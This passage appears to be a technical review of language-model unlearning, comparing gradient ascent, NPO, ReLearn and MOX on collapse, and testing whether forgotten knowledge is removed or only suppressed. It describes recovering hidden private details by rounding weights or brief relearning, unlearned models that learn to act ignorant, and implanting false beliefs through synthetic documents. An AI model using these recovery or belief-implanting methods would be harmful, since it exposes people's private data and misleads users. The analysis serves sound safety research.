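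However, the plots show the end points of two different methods rather than two moments in one run. NPO may have reached an earlier stage of the same process, but the comparison can't establish that. Xu and colleagues also don't state in their text how many prompts the plots cover. Li and colleagues provide better evidence for the sequence because they followed groups of alternative answers during training and saw them rise and then fall under gradient ascent.

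Gemma, which had put almost all its probability on one token, behaved differently. Reverse optimisation flattened the peak and spread the probability more evenly over random tokens, and no runner-up took over at any stage. This is compatible with the squeezing effect, in which one alternative pulls ahead of another more slowly the closer their probabilities are. If a hundred alternatives share the last 1 per cent almost equally, they rise together and none quickly becomes a clear winner.

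None of this requires a conflict, because any method that lowers the top token's probability has to raise the probability of other tokens, whether or not the top token expresses something the model knows.

### One question, layer by layer

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's activations become probabilities. Researchers can also apply the output step to an earlier layer and get a provisional prediction. In the technique that Xu and colleagues cite for this analysis, known as the tuned lens, the prediction at layer $l$ is

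$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,T_l(h_l)\big)$$

where $h_l$ stands for the activations at that layer, $W$ for the output weights and $T_l$ for a small correction fitted to the layer.

The analysis covered a single prompt, "Carlos Rivera's mailing address is". The original model's layers produced general words such as "address" and "location", and part of the answer, "Colomb". ReLearn's middle and later layers produced "located", "address" and "Carlos", but not the answer. The NPO model produced "address" before the 20th layer and then only "at".

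Xu and colleagues conclude that reverse optimisation stops the model from gradually refining what it retrieves. But the readout also shows that the NPO model still connected the prompt with addresses more than halfway through the network, which doesn't fit well with the claim that it no longer understood the question. The failure appeared later, when the model had to turn the topic into words. Wang and colleagues found the largest gradient effects in the first third of the same type of model, so the layers that training affects most need not be where the failure appears.

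Their other measurement on this prompt is the KL divergence between each layer's prediction and the final one. It changed gradually in the original and ReLearn models but abruptly in the gradient ascent and NPO models. Part of this follows from the collapse itself. If the final layer is certain of "at", the divergence from an earlier prediction is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{final}}\,\|\,p_l) = -\ln p_l(\text{at})$$

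A layer that gives "at" a probability of 0.001 has a divergence of 6.9, and the divergence falls to near zero once "at" gets almost all the probability. The abrupt change is therefore the same failure measured another way. A correction fitted to the original model could also be inaccurate for an unlearned one, and Xu and colleagues do not say whether they refitted it.

### The circuit diagrams

The remaining analysis uses the LM Transparency Tool, a program that draws the connections whose contribution to a prediction is above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.06, the diagrams for the original, gradient ascent and NPO models looked alike, while ReLearn's had fewer connections to the sensitive names and details. At 0.08, the diagrams for the original and ReLearn models were empty, but those for the gradient ascent and NPO models still showed some strong connections, particularly to the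 wording of questions such as "How does … background …?"

Xu and colleagues infer that reverse optimisation makes a model "over-forget" particular question patterns, while ReLearn weakens the model's links to the people involved. The diagrams support the claim about ReLearn better than the one about reverse optimisation. A stronger connection to a question's wording shows that the wording influences the prediction more. This could happen because the model has learned to answer a certain kind of question with "at", so it may have acquired a habit as much as lost one.

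The tool also shows the connections behind whichever token the model predicts, which is "at" for a collapsed model and a real answer for the original model. So the diagrams differ partly because the predictions differ. The comparison also uses only two thresholds, and a connection that grows from 0.079 to 0.081 would look new at the higher one.

All three analyses compare models after training has finished. The researchers did not cut a connection to see whether fluent text returned, or vary the amount of conflict while keeping everything else the same. They also did not compare the version of NPO they analysed, which scored 1.11 out of 5 for fluency, with NPO plus the KL penalty, which stayed fluent in their own results. Both versions opposed the same stored facts with the same forgetting objective, so the difference in fluency must come from the protection of other knowledge, the choice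 of layers to update or the interaction between them.

### Certainty or randomness

Xu and colleagues' gradient ascent model repeated "at" 128 times, until it reached the limit on reply length. A random choice of words would not produce that, although they describe the damaged model as having moved towards randomness. The low perplexities also seem inconsistent with random word choice. For five of the eight versions of gradient ascent and NPO on KnowUnDo, Llama's replies to forget-set questions had a perplexity between 1.27 and 1.86. If the model that wrote the text also scored it, a perplexity of 1.3 would mean that it gave its own words a probability of about 0.77 on average.

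The model damaged by unlearning probably did not score its own replies. Xu and colleagues call perplexity the model's confidence in what it generates, but they don't name the model that computed it. Before unlearning, Llama reproduced the TOFU answers almost word for word, with a ROUGE-L score of 0.98. A model that has memorised a text this well gives nearly every token a probability close to 1, so its perplexity on its own replies should also be close to 1. The reported perplexity is 17.00, so it seems likely that a different model scored the replies, or that the original model scored them without seeing the questions. In either case, a low perplexity would not show how certain the damaged model was.

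The repetition doesn't prove that the model is certain either, because of how the researchers generated replies. They sampled from only the five most likely tokens, at a temperature of 0.7, which exaggerates the differences between them. They then kept only as many of the five as were needed to reach 90 per cent of their combined probability. With these settings, a token that is at least about 12.3 times as likely as each of the next four is always chosen. A model could give "at" a probability of 0.13 and each of its four closest rivals 0.01, with the other 0.83 spread over thousands of tokens, and still write only "at".

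Other results do look like randomness. Six of the eight Gemma versions had average perplexities above 1,700 on forget-set questions, and some exceeded $10^{13}$. A few extreme replies could dominate those averages, but the averages still differ greatly from Llama's on the same data.

So collapse may take more than one form. A common feature is that the model stops responding to differences between questions. This could happen because it gives the same word a high probability everywhere, or because its predictions are so flat that a slight lead for one word decides every reply. Only the first fits a definition of collapse in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which a model assigns one token a probability near 1 in almost every context. Measuring the entropy of the damaged model's full predictions would distinguish the two.

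### Training that contradicts what a model knows

If a clash with stored knowledge causes collapse, counterfactual training should cause it more readily than gradient ascent. Take the model from the earlier examples, which gives the true answer a probability of 0.90 and three alternatives 0.08, 0.015 and 0.005. The first gradient ascent step changes the logits by a vector of length 0.13 times the step size. If ordinary training instead teaches the token with probability 0.015 as a false answer, the length is 1.34 times the step size, about ten times as large.

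Yet Mekala and colleagues' models stayed useful after ordinary training on invented alternatives. Such training can still damage a model, as the high Retain Costs of false answers on RWKU+ show. Models there lost facts and made things up more often, but the researchers did not report gibberish.

The best evidence that contradiction does special harm comes from research outside unlearning. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of teaching a model new facts with the effects of teaching it facts that contradict old ones. The researchers taught GPT-2-small, an early and very small language model, 2,000 simple statements from a collection called CounterFact, such as "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French", and then 1,000 others. Afterwards, the model still answered about 93 per cent of the original 2,000 correctly.

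Next they taught the model statements that contradicted facts from the second group, and retested it on the original 2,000 facts, which were unrelated to the changes. The table gives accuracy on the unrelated facts, then on the contradicting ones. "Selected neurons" means training changed only the 8,000 neurons with the largest gradients on the new statements.

| Contradicting facts | All weights | Selected neurons |
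|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11, 1.00 | 0.60, 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.24, 1.00 | 0.54, 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.18, 0.99 | 0.20, 1.00 |

Updating all the model's weights to teach it only ten facts that contradicted what it had learned destroyed most of the unrelated facts. The same pattern appeared in two larger models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J-6B. The training used ordinary gradient descent on short, well-formed sentences, so neither an unbounded objective nor a reversed gradient can explain the damage.

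Several differences besides contradiction could have contributed. When all the weights were trainable, the contradicting facts needed twice as many passes through the data as new ones did. The contradicting facts also came after an extra round of training that did not include the original facts. The starting gradients differ modestly too. The gradient at the logits for an unlikely new answer has a length of about 1 when the model spreads its probability over many answers, and $\sqrt{2}$, or 41 per cent more, when it puts all its probability on a different answer.

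Extra training can't be the whole explanation. In the LoRA runs, Clemente and colleagues used the same training settings for both kinds of fact. The models then learned fewer of the contradicting facts and still lost unrelated facts.

However, the amount of damage also depends on which weights change. With ten contradictions, both columns of the table show nearly perfect learning, but unrelated accuracy was 0.11 in one and 0.60 in the other. The damage also didn't always increase with the number of contradictions. Ten did more harm than a hundred when all the weights could change, although the ten-fact result varied considerably between runs.

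These experiments measured only whether the model answered correctly, not how fluently, so they cannot show that contradiction makes a model repeat itself. They are more relevant to replacement answers than to gradient ascent, because in the same way, a false email address contradicts the one the model has stored. ReLearn's vague replies mostly avoid this contradiction, because a sentence about "conventional electronic communication channels" is compatible with the stored address.

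Clemente and colleagues also show that simple classifiers can use a model's activations and gradients to sort statements into familiar, new and contradicting ones, with 95 per cent accuracy for the original GPT-2 and over 99 per cent for a version trained on the known facts. This comes close to the missing measure of conflict. But gradient ascent trains on the true statement with the sign of the update reversed, and the classifiers would presumably label that text as familiar. Any conflict gradient ascent creates comes from the update, not the content of the training text, so evidence about contradictory statements may not apply to it.

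### Forgetting by memorising first

Model extrapolation (MOX), the method of Huang and colleagues, never trains a model against what it knows. It first trains the original model further on the forget set with ordinary gradient descent, so that the model memorises the material even better. A KL penalty keeps its predictions on the retain set close to the original's. If $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ stands for the original weights and $\theta_{\mathrm{mem}}$ for the weights after this extra memorisation, the final model is

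$$\theta_{\mathrm{for}} = \theta_{\mathrm{ref}} - \alpha\,(\theta_{\mathrm{mem}} - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The method calculates how much memorisation changed each weight, then moves the original weight $\alpha$ times as far in the opposite direction. If memorising raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.51, the method with $\alpha = 4$ sets it to 0.46. This builds on earlier work on task vectors, which found that subtracting the weight changes from fine-tuning on a task makes a model worse at that task.

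Huang and colleagues tested it on the news articles in MUSE with Llama-2-7B. The columns give scores for reproducing the forgotten articles word for word, answering questions about them and answering questions about the articles to retain:

| Model | Word for word | Forgotten articles | Retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
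| Gradient ascent, retain loss | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MOX, $\alpha = 2$ | 18.2 | 19.8 | 55.2 |
| MOX, $\alpha = 4$ | 1.2 | 1.6 | 54.9 |
| MOX, $\alpha = 8$ | 0.8 | 1.1 | 49.5 |

At $\alpha = 4$, MOX removed nearly everything the test could detect, far more than retraining would. It kept 54.9 of the original 55.2 points on the retained articles, while gradient ascent and NPO lost all 55.2.

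The researchers then compared the directions in which training had moved the weights. The NPO model had moved almost exactly opposite to the memorisation model, and therefore in nearly the same direction as MOX. MOX is opposite to the memorisation model by construction, so only the NPO result is informative. The researchers show these results in a chart but don't give the cosine similarities in the text.

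This suggests that moving away from the memorised facts isn't enough to cause collapse. However, cosine similarity ignores distance, and even when two changes have a similarity of 0.95, each has a component perpendicular to the other that is 31 per cent of its own length. If NPO moved much further than MOX, that component could have done a lot of damage. The comparison also used NPO to represent gradient ascent, whose own direction may differ.

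A more serious problem is that MOX had a retain term, while the gradient ascent and NPO baselines with zero scores had none. Two other versions of gradient ascent also had a retain term, so comparing MOX with them is fairer. MOX still beats both, by 27.6 and 10.1 points on the retained articles, and forgets more. But there is no MUSE result for MOX without its KL penalty, so it's unclear how much of the advantage comes from extrapolation.

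Huang and colleagues did remove the penalty on TOFU, and MOX then performed almost the same as gradient ascent. ROUGE-L on retained questions was 0.86 for MOX and 0.85 for gradient ascent. Neither method had removed much knowledge, though, since the models still gave the forget-set answers a probability of about 0.77. In the paper's main TOFU results, gradient ascent and NPO also lose almost no utility, but an appendix reports that both lose a great deal when the model has to forget 5 per cent of the authors in the dataset. The main results therefore seem to come from runs that stopped before collapse, so they can't show whether MOX prevents collapse.

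### Direction and distance

MOX limits its updates in two ways that gradient ascent does not. The memorisation phase slows down by itself, as ordinary training does, and the subtraction afterwards covers a fixed distance that the researcher chooses through $\alpha$.

Huang and colleagues trained models on the TOFU forget set with gradient ascent and with gradient descent, keeping the examples and retain loss the same and changing only the sign of the forget loss. They tried a range of weights on the forget loss. At every weight, ascent moved the model further from the original and reduced its utility more than descent did.

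The two highest settings of $\alpha$, 4 and 8, give a cleaner test because going from 4 to 8 doubles the distance the weights move along the same line, with no further training. Word-for-word recall hardly changed, but the score on retained articles fell from 54.9 to 49.5, so distance alone can do damage. This drop was small compared with the complete loss under gradient ascent, so distance along this line does not by itself explain the collapse.

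Huang and colleagues also offer a proof that their training cannot collapse. They assume that the loss is smooth, that a condition linking the gradient's size to the remaining loss holds everywhere, and that the model can fit the data exactly. Gradient descent then reaches the lowest possible loss, so it cannot end at a model that always predicts the same token, which would have a higher loss. But the proof covers only the intermediate memorisation model, not the subtraction that produces the final model.

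The argument for the subtraction relies on a model's output changing roughly in proportion to small changes in its weights. This approximation can't explain strong forgetting. A loss cannot fall below zero, so memorisation can lower the loss $\ell$ on a text by at most $\ell$. If the response were proportional, the final loss would be at most $(1+\alpha)\ell$. With $\alpha = 4$, a token that started with a probability of 0.9 would still have a probability of at least $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. Where MOX removes well-memorised text almost completely, it must rely on effects outside this approximation.

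MOX could also support the conflict explanation. Its training agrees with what the model has stored, so on this view there is no conflict to cause a collapse. Huang and colleagues come close to this view when they state as a principle that later training should never reverse the gradient of the original training, but they don't test the principle separately. MOX both avoids conflict and limits distance, so its results alone can't show which of the two prevents a collapse.

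### Predictions that differ

Other experiments distinguish better between the explanations. In the table below, "conflict" means training against stored facts, because the term's other meaning is the same as drift.

| Experiment | Conflict predicts | Drift predicts | Squeezing predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent that weakens on forgotten tokens | Much of the damage remains | Most of the damage disappears | The likeliest alternative still gains | Most of the damage disappeared |
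| Ordinary training on false answers | Severe damage | Limited damage, because updates shrink | Probability moves to the false answer | Mostly fluent text, with varying loss of other knowledge |
| Ascent on a known answer | Random words replace it | Nothing specific | A likely alternative replaces it | Often a likely alternative, then unrelated words |

Weighted gradient ascent is the strongest evidence against conflict as the main cause of damage to a model's other abilities. It pushes hardest while the model still knows the answer, when conflict with stored knowledge should be greatest, and stops after that, yet it spares those abilities. Jang and colleagues likewise preserved their largest model's other abilities by stopping early, even though they had trained it against passages it had memorized.

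The conflict explanation does better on false answers, where Clemente and colleagues found far more damage than the drift explanation predicts. It may therefore describe a real harm of replacement answers but explain gibberish poorly. The squeezing explanation correctly predicts the early shift to likely alternatives, but none of the three explanations predicts that "at" will eventually become the most likely word. "At" even occurs in the answers to be forgotten, as in "emailing her at", so it doesn't become the most likely word simply because gradient ascent left it alone.

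A more direct test would apply gradient ascent to facts that the model has never learned. Using TOFU's method, researchers could invent two similar groups of authors, teach a model about only one of them, and then run the same number of ascent steps on each group separately, applying the loss only to the names, dates and places. If opposition to stored knowledge causes the collapse, ascent on the unknown authors should do little harm. The drift explanation predicts that ascent on the unknown authors should do more harm than ascent on the known ones, at least early on, because gradient ascent pushes hardest on tokens that are already unlikely.

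## Whether either approach removes the knowledge or hides it

When an unlearned model responds to a prompt about Carlos Rivera's address by repeating "at" or making a vague remark about postal services, its weights may still hold enough information to reproduce the street. Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by their designers' intentions, classing gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, and training on refusals or incorrect answers as suppression. But they argue that gradient ascent usually ends in suppression too. No theory guarantees that it removes the influence of the forget set, and its loss improves whenever the model makes more errors on that text, which the model can do by learning to recognise the text and respond badly to it.

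Ren and colleagues argue that LoRA cannot erase anything, whatever the loss, because it leaves the original weights frozen. This is clearly true while the developer stores the added matrices separately, since deleting them restores the original model. Once the developer adds the matrices into the weights and releases only the result, an outsider can't simply delete them, and only experiments can show how much knowledge the merged weights still contain. This applies to both approaches, since Xu and colleagues trained ReLearn and all its baselines with LoRA.

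Adversarial prompts sometimes produce answers that ordinary questions no longer do. However, Ren and colleagues cite evidence that attacks that directly optimise the input embeddings can also produce text the model never learned. Other tests change the model's weights or examine its activations.

### Rounding the weights

A computer stores each weight with limited precision. The float16 format keeps ten binary digits after the leading 1, and bfloat16 keeps seven. Near 0.05, neighbouring numbers are about 0.00003 apart in float16 and about 0.00024 apart in bfloat16. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.0500 to 0.0501, float16 can represent the change, but bfloat16 rounds both values to 0.05005. If much of the unlearning consists of changes this small, converting the model from float16 to bfloat16 can undo part of it.

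Xu and colleagues converted their unlearned models from float16 to bfloat16 and repeated the KnowUnDo test. The forgetting rate fell by 9.7 per cent for gradient ascent and 18.2 per cent for NPO, and rose by 1.4 per cent for ReLearn. The gradient ascent and NPO models still wrote mostly unreadable text, but some of their replies revealed private details.

Rounding a model's weights adds no information about anyone, so a detail that reappears afterward must still have been recoverable from the weights, unless the model guessed it. A detail that reappears after fine-tuning may not have been recoverable before, because fine-tuning can add information.

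The percentages overstate ReLearn's advantage, however, because it had forgotten less to begin with. Applying the reported changes to the forgetting rates in the main Llama results gives roughly 0.90 for gradient ascent, 0.81 for NPO and 0.89 for ReLearn, so gradient ascent and ReLearn end up about level. Gibberish still counts as forgetting in the gradient ascent figure, and ReLearn's small rise could be sampling noise.

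The learning rate may also explain part of the difference. Xu and colleagues trained these versions of gradient ascent and NPO at half of ReLearn's learning rate, and smaller changes are easier to round away. However, both baselines made more passes through their data and used SURE, which should protect against recovery after rounding. ReLearn's result shows that the changes behind its new behaviour are large enough to survive the conversion, but a large change can hide a fact as well as remove it. Converting between two 16-bit formats is also mild compared with compressing a model to 4 bits.

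### Looking at internal states

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The simplest kind computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the activations at some layer and only $w$ and $b are fitted. If such a probe can identify which of the authors the model was trained to forget have a doctor for a father, including authors not used to fit the probe, then the activations still carry that information.

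Some of the probe's success may come from clues in the question, so its results need to be compared with those from a retrained model. A probe can also succeed on information that the model never uses when it writes. Failure is even weaker evidence, because the information may be there in a form that the probe's formula can't detect.

Ren and colleagues describe an experiment that compared a model's activations on TOFU questions about forgotten authors, retained authors and authors the model had never seen. After unlearning, the activations for retained and unseen authors lay close together, while those for forgotten authors formed a distant cluster. A model retrained without the forgotten authors should not separate them from unseen ones, because it would have seen neither. The separation tended to be wider when forgetting was stronger. When a prompt combined a question about a forgotten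 author with an ordinary one, the model got worse at the ordinary question too.

Ren and colleagues conclude that the forget-set question serves as a signal to act ignorant. The clusters support this, but recognising an author requires less information than remembering his address, so a model could lose every fact about him and still treat his name differently.

Researchers can also copy activations or weights from the original model into the unlearned one to see which restore the answer. Ren and colleagues cite such experiments by Hong and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning mainly changed coefficients near the output and left the stored knowledge in place. Copying weights is more informative than copying activations, because a copied activation may already contain the answer.

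Evidence from inside the model is more limited for replacement answers. Xu and colleagues did not find the address when they read out the layers of a model trained with ReLearn, but they tested only one prompt and did not include a retrained model for comparison.

### Training the model again

A relearning test fine-tunes an unlearned model briefly and measures how much of the forgotten knowledge returns. If the training text contains the test answers, a high score doesn't show that the knowledge survived unlearning, because the model may have learned the answers again. Researchers therefore fine-tune on some of the forgotten facts and test on the rest, or fine-tune only on other material. The best control is a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten data and then given the same fine-tuning. Its gains come from the fine-tuning text or from guessing, so only recovery beyond those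 gains suggests that the unlearned model still had the knowledge in its weights.

Deeb and Roger (2024) compared the two approaches, using gradient difference for gradient ascent and random incorrect answers for replacement training. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on other, independent ones. Ren and colleagues summarise the result as showing that current methods fail to remove information from the weights, since the fine-tuning also brought back the independent facts. This suggests that the models had learned to answer wrongly in general, and that training on a few true answers was enough to reverse this. ReLearn's varied, vague replies might give a different result, though, because random incorrect answers are a crude kind of replacement.

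Huang and colleagues ran a relearning test on MOX, which subtracts the weight changes produced by extra memorisation. They used Llama-2-7B and the hazardous-knowledge benchmark WMDP, on which the original model scored 5.21. The last column below is calculated from their figures:

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | Gain | Share of the lost score regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.53 | 4.88 | 3.35 | 91 per cent |
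| NPO | 0.98 | 5.01 | 4.03 | 95 per cent |
| MOX | 0.54 | 3.82 | 3.28 | 70 per cent |

Huang and colleagues call MOX much more resistant than the other methods, but "somewhat more resistant" would be a fair description. Brief training restored most of the score MOX had removed, and MOX regained almost exactly as much as gradient ascent. This was a smaller share of what had been removed, because MOX started and finished lower. Huang and colleagues don't explain the scale, which can't be percentage accuracy, since guessing on WMDP's four-option questions would give about 25. They also report no repeated runs, so the difference of 0.07 between MOX and gradient ascent means little.

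### Recovery without the forgotten text

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) include the retrained control in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They unlearned TOFU authors from Llama 3.2 models and then fine-tuned the models on retain data, forget data or both. The table gives extraction strength for the one-billion-weight model. Extraction strength is higher when the model can complete more of the forgotten answers. RMU is a method that scrambles internal representations.

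| Method | Before relearning | Retain data | Forget data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.401 |
| Gradient difference | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.264 | 0.441 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |

The retrained model hardly gained anything, so teaching can't explain the rise in the others. After gradient ascent, training on retain data alone more than tripled the score, although that data contained none of the forgotten answers. Utility also rose, from 0.20 to 0.60. Gradient ascent had damaged the model so badly that it couldn't produce the answers, and repairing the general damage brought many of them back. A low score from a collapsed model is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge was removed.

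NPO gained less than gradient ascent when the fine-tuning used both kinds of data, as it did with the three-billion-weight model. Huang and colleagues found the opposite order on WMDP. The ranking of reverse methods evidently depends on the material and on how far each run went. Chen and colleagues' main comparison includes no method that trains on replacement answers.

Huang and colleagues think MOX is resistant because it moves the model further from the original. Chen and colleagues dispute that distance is the deciding factor. In a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights, the gradient for each weight is proportional to that weight's input activation. If an input's activation is zero throughout the retain data, fine-tuning on that data can't change the weights attached to it, so any unlearning done in those weights remains.

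Their score, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), measures whether unlearning changed such weights. For the weight $W_{ij}$, with average input strengths $x_j^f$ on forget data and $x_j^r$ on retain data, they define

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r + \epsilon}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f + \epsilon}, \qquad \mathrm{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

where $D$ contains the squared weight changes and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Across 30 unlearned models, a higher score went with less recovery (a rank correlation of −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance).

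Most of that success seems to come from distinguishing pruning, which sets selected weights to zero, from ordinary fine-tuning. On the one-billion-weight model, the four methods in the table score between 0.000 and 0.004, while the pruned models score from 0.39 to 3.16. Among the four methods the order reverses, since NPO has the lowest score and the smallest average recovery, while RMU has the highest score and the largest average recovery. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score ranks fine-tuned models only coarsely.

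Their own pruning method resists relearning much better. Its strongest version's score rose only from 0.055 to 0.104 after training on both kinds of data. But that version reduced utility to 0.38 even before relearning, well below the retrained model's 0.60.

### Stopping short of the retrained model

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, looked for a pattern across fourteen methods. They measured the margin between the right token $y$ and its strongest rival:

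$$m = \ln p_y - \ln \max_{v \neq y} p_v$$

In the Rivera example, the margin of "5000" over "located" falls from about 2 to about −5 after eight steps of gradient ascent. Yin and colleagues measured the margin at the point in each answer where the model was least certain, and compared it with a retrained model's.

Yin and colleagues tested each method on three sizes of Llama 3 model, making 42 combinations. In 41 of them, the unlearned model still favoured the right token more than the retrained model did. The exception was gradient difference on the largest model, which had also lost its general abilities. The team treated plain gradient ascent separately because its margin in favour of the right token keeps falling until the model collapses.

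Their explanation starts from a simple inequality. The strongest rival can have a probability of at most $1 - p_y$, so

$$m \geq \ln \frac{p_y}{1 - p_y}$$

If retain training keeps the right-hand side above the retrained model's margin, the unlearned model's margin can't fall that low. This is plausible for NPO and similar losses, because their push against a token fades as the token becomes unlikely, while the retain loss continues to support wording that the forget and retain sets share. About 44 per cent of the word pairs in TOFU's forget set also occur in its retain set.

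The mechanism that protects a model from collapse may also leave its forgetting easy to reverse. But Yin and colleagues assume the lower limit for gradient difference and several other methods instead of deriving it, so the measured margins are better evidence than the theorem.

For the relearning test, they fine-tuned each model on twenty forget-set examples and tested it on others. Every method showed substantial recovery, and the margin before relearning helped predict how much. The average ROUGE-L score after relearning was 0.41, but this alone doesn't show that much knowledge was recovered, because Llama-2-7B scored only slightly lower on TOFU before it was trained on any of the fictional authors. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it shows why a relearning score needs a retrained control.

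Yin and colleagues then added a loss that keeps lowering the margin as long as it is above the retrained model's. The average score after relearning fell to 0.18, but the model also lost some of the knowledge it was meant to keep. When the smallest model was trained to forget 10 per cent of the authors, its margins ended up on average 30.8 below those of the retrained model, which had never seen the data. The right token's odds against the most likely alternative were therefore more than $10^{13}$ times lower than in the retrained model. The smallest model resists relearning because it has forgotten far more than retraining would have made it forget, and an outsider may be able to detect this.

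Two of the methods, UNDIAL and JensUn, resemble forward learning because they train the model towards a fixed target. Both stayed above the retrained model's margin at all three sizes, so having a fixed target wasn't enough to bring the margin down to that level. This result doesn't show whether replacement answers rank above or below NPO.

In the earlier four-token example, the old answer's margin after ten steps is about −3.0 with replacement training, −4.7 with gradient ascent and −9.3 with DPO. If a low margin does protect against relearning, replacement training should be the easiest of the three to reverse and DPO the hardest. This is only a hypothesis about real models, because the example treats logits as free parameters.

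### Planting the knowledge in known weights

Behavioural tests can't check whether unlearning changed the weights that stored a fact, because nobody knows which weights those are. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this in *LACUNA* by choosing the weights in advance. They trained OLMo models with one and seven billion weights on a mixture of ordinary text and personal data about 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights. Text about people in a group could update only that group's weights, while ordinary text could update all of them.

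After unlearning three of the groups, they scored how well the changes were concentrated in the right weights. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups shows stronger signs of editing than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere, so changes made at random would score 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored 0.515, meaning its changes were spread nearly at random over the weights that held the addresses and the weights that didn't. It still suppressed the addresses almost as well as any method in the test.

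Boglioni and colleagues also ran gradient difference with the updates confined to the right weights. This version scored 0.915 on location, largely because of that restriction. To test relearning, they fine-tuned each model on other people's personal data, then asked it about 100 forgotten people, up to 200 times each. The confined version leaked the fewest email addresses. SimNPO leaked more, and large parts of the forget set came back in models trained with two methods that first try to locate the knowledge.

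This suggests that gradient ascent can do more than hide a fact when it changes the right weights. But SimNPO resisted relearning equally well for phone and driving-licence numbers, even though its changes were poorly targeted. Email addresses often resemble their owners' names, so a model with 200 attempts may also guess some of them. An ordinary model may not store knowledge in any small set of weights that a developer could target.

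### Obscured or replaced

*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) argues that teaching a model wrong or irrelevant answers adds knowledge without removing any. Earlier results give this objection some support. The old answer can remain the model's second choice after replacement training, and ordinary refusal training did very poorly on Dorna and colleagues' measures of forgetting.

Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO) can also hide knowledge without removing it. After NPO, a model can still give the true answer in other words, and training on retain data alone brought answers back after gradient ascent.

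Research on implanted facts gives a partial answer. In Anthropic's work on synthetic document finetuning, researchers train a model on many generated documents that all treat a false claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tests whether models apply such a claim to questions several steps removed from it, maintain it when challenged, and represent it internally as they do genuine knowledge. Claims implanted through documents often pass these tests, but those that contradict basic facts about the world do less well. A replacement can therefore change much more than the wording of one reply.

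Ye and colleagues' experiments on famous people point the same way, because Llama forgot more when the invented passages about a person all agreed.

A model that relies on the replacement fact in every test of belief may still keep the original in a form that fine-tuning can revive. Testing for this would require implanting false addresses for a group of people, fine-tuning the model on the true addresses of some of them, and checking whether it then gives the true addresses of the rest. ReLearn can't be defended on the ground that the model believes the replacement, because its vague answers give the model no new address to believe.
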